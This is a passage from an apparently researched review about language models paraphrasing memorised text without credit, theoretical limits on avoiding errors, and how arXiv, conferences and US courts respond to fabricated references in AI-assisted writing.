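Methods against copying could increase disguised paraphrase. ParaPO trains models to reword memorised passages, and BloomScrub rewrites copied runs instead of crediting them. The researchers measured matching words, so their results do not show how many of the new sentences still depend on one author's work. *CopyBench* (2024) provides the closest evidence. It found that methods that reduced copied wording did too little about copied events and characters, which some models trained to follow instructions may even have copied more often. This shows that non-literal copying can persist when literal copying falls, but not that reducing literal copying causes non-literal copying.

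Search may also lead models to reword sources without credit instead of inventing content, since a retrieved article gives them something real to condense. Researchers have instead measured citation errors, finding that models with search fabricate far fewer references but still attach wrong identifiers to many real ones. To test for uncredited rewording, researchers would need to ask a model the same questions with and without search and check its answers for material from sources it did not name.

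Theory suggests that a model cannot avoid every error and still cover everything worth writing. A model can avoid the bound that Kalai and colleagues proved by declining to answer more often, but it then covers less. In 2024, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas proved that, for many collections of possible languages, a model that learns only from valid examples cannot both avoid invalid output and eventually cover the full range of valid output. Adding examples labelled as wrong can make both possible, which is one reason to expect feedback after pretraining to help. These results describe idealised learners, so they do not show how many correct answers a real chatbot must give up to avoid errors.

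### Rules on fabricated references

In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, wrote that clear evidence of this "means we can't trust anything in the paper" (quoted in FlowingData, 2026). The evidence must be "incontrovertible", such as citations to papers that do not exist or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). This high standard protects honest authors, because reference checkers often flag sound citations.

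arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection program and through readers' complaints. After the year, an author can ask to return, but may first have to submit work that has passed peer review, typically three times. All co-authors are usually responsible if they agreed to be listed. For a collaboration of thousands, arXiv leaves it to the group to identify and discipline the person who submitted the paper.

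Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reported that research integrity specialists welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. arXiv's record supports their doubts, since its moderators had let most fabricated references through. Conferences, including ACL 2026, have also begun to check references.

Courts rely mainly on duties that predate language models. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which Castel applied in the Avianca case, requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before they sign a filing. Some judges have added their own rules. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify that a person had checked any AI-drafted text. Penalties have also grown, from $5,000 in the Avianca case to more than $110,000 in an order, reported by Voss, against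 lawyers who had submitted 15 non-existent cases and eight fabricated quotations.

None of this yet shows that the rules work. Court cases multiplied in late 2025, two years after the widely reported Avianca sanction, and Charlotin credits the decline in 2026 mainly to better AI tools. Both large audits of references on arXiv ended before its ban began. Repeating Zhao and colleagues' measurement on papers posted since May 2026, with SSRN for comparison, would show whether fabricated references fell faster on arXiv, but not whether authors had begun to read the works they cite.
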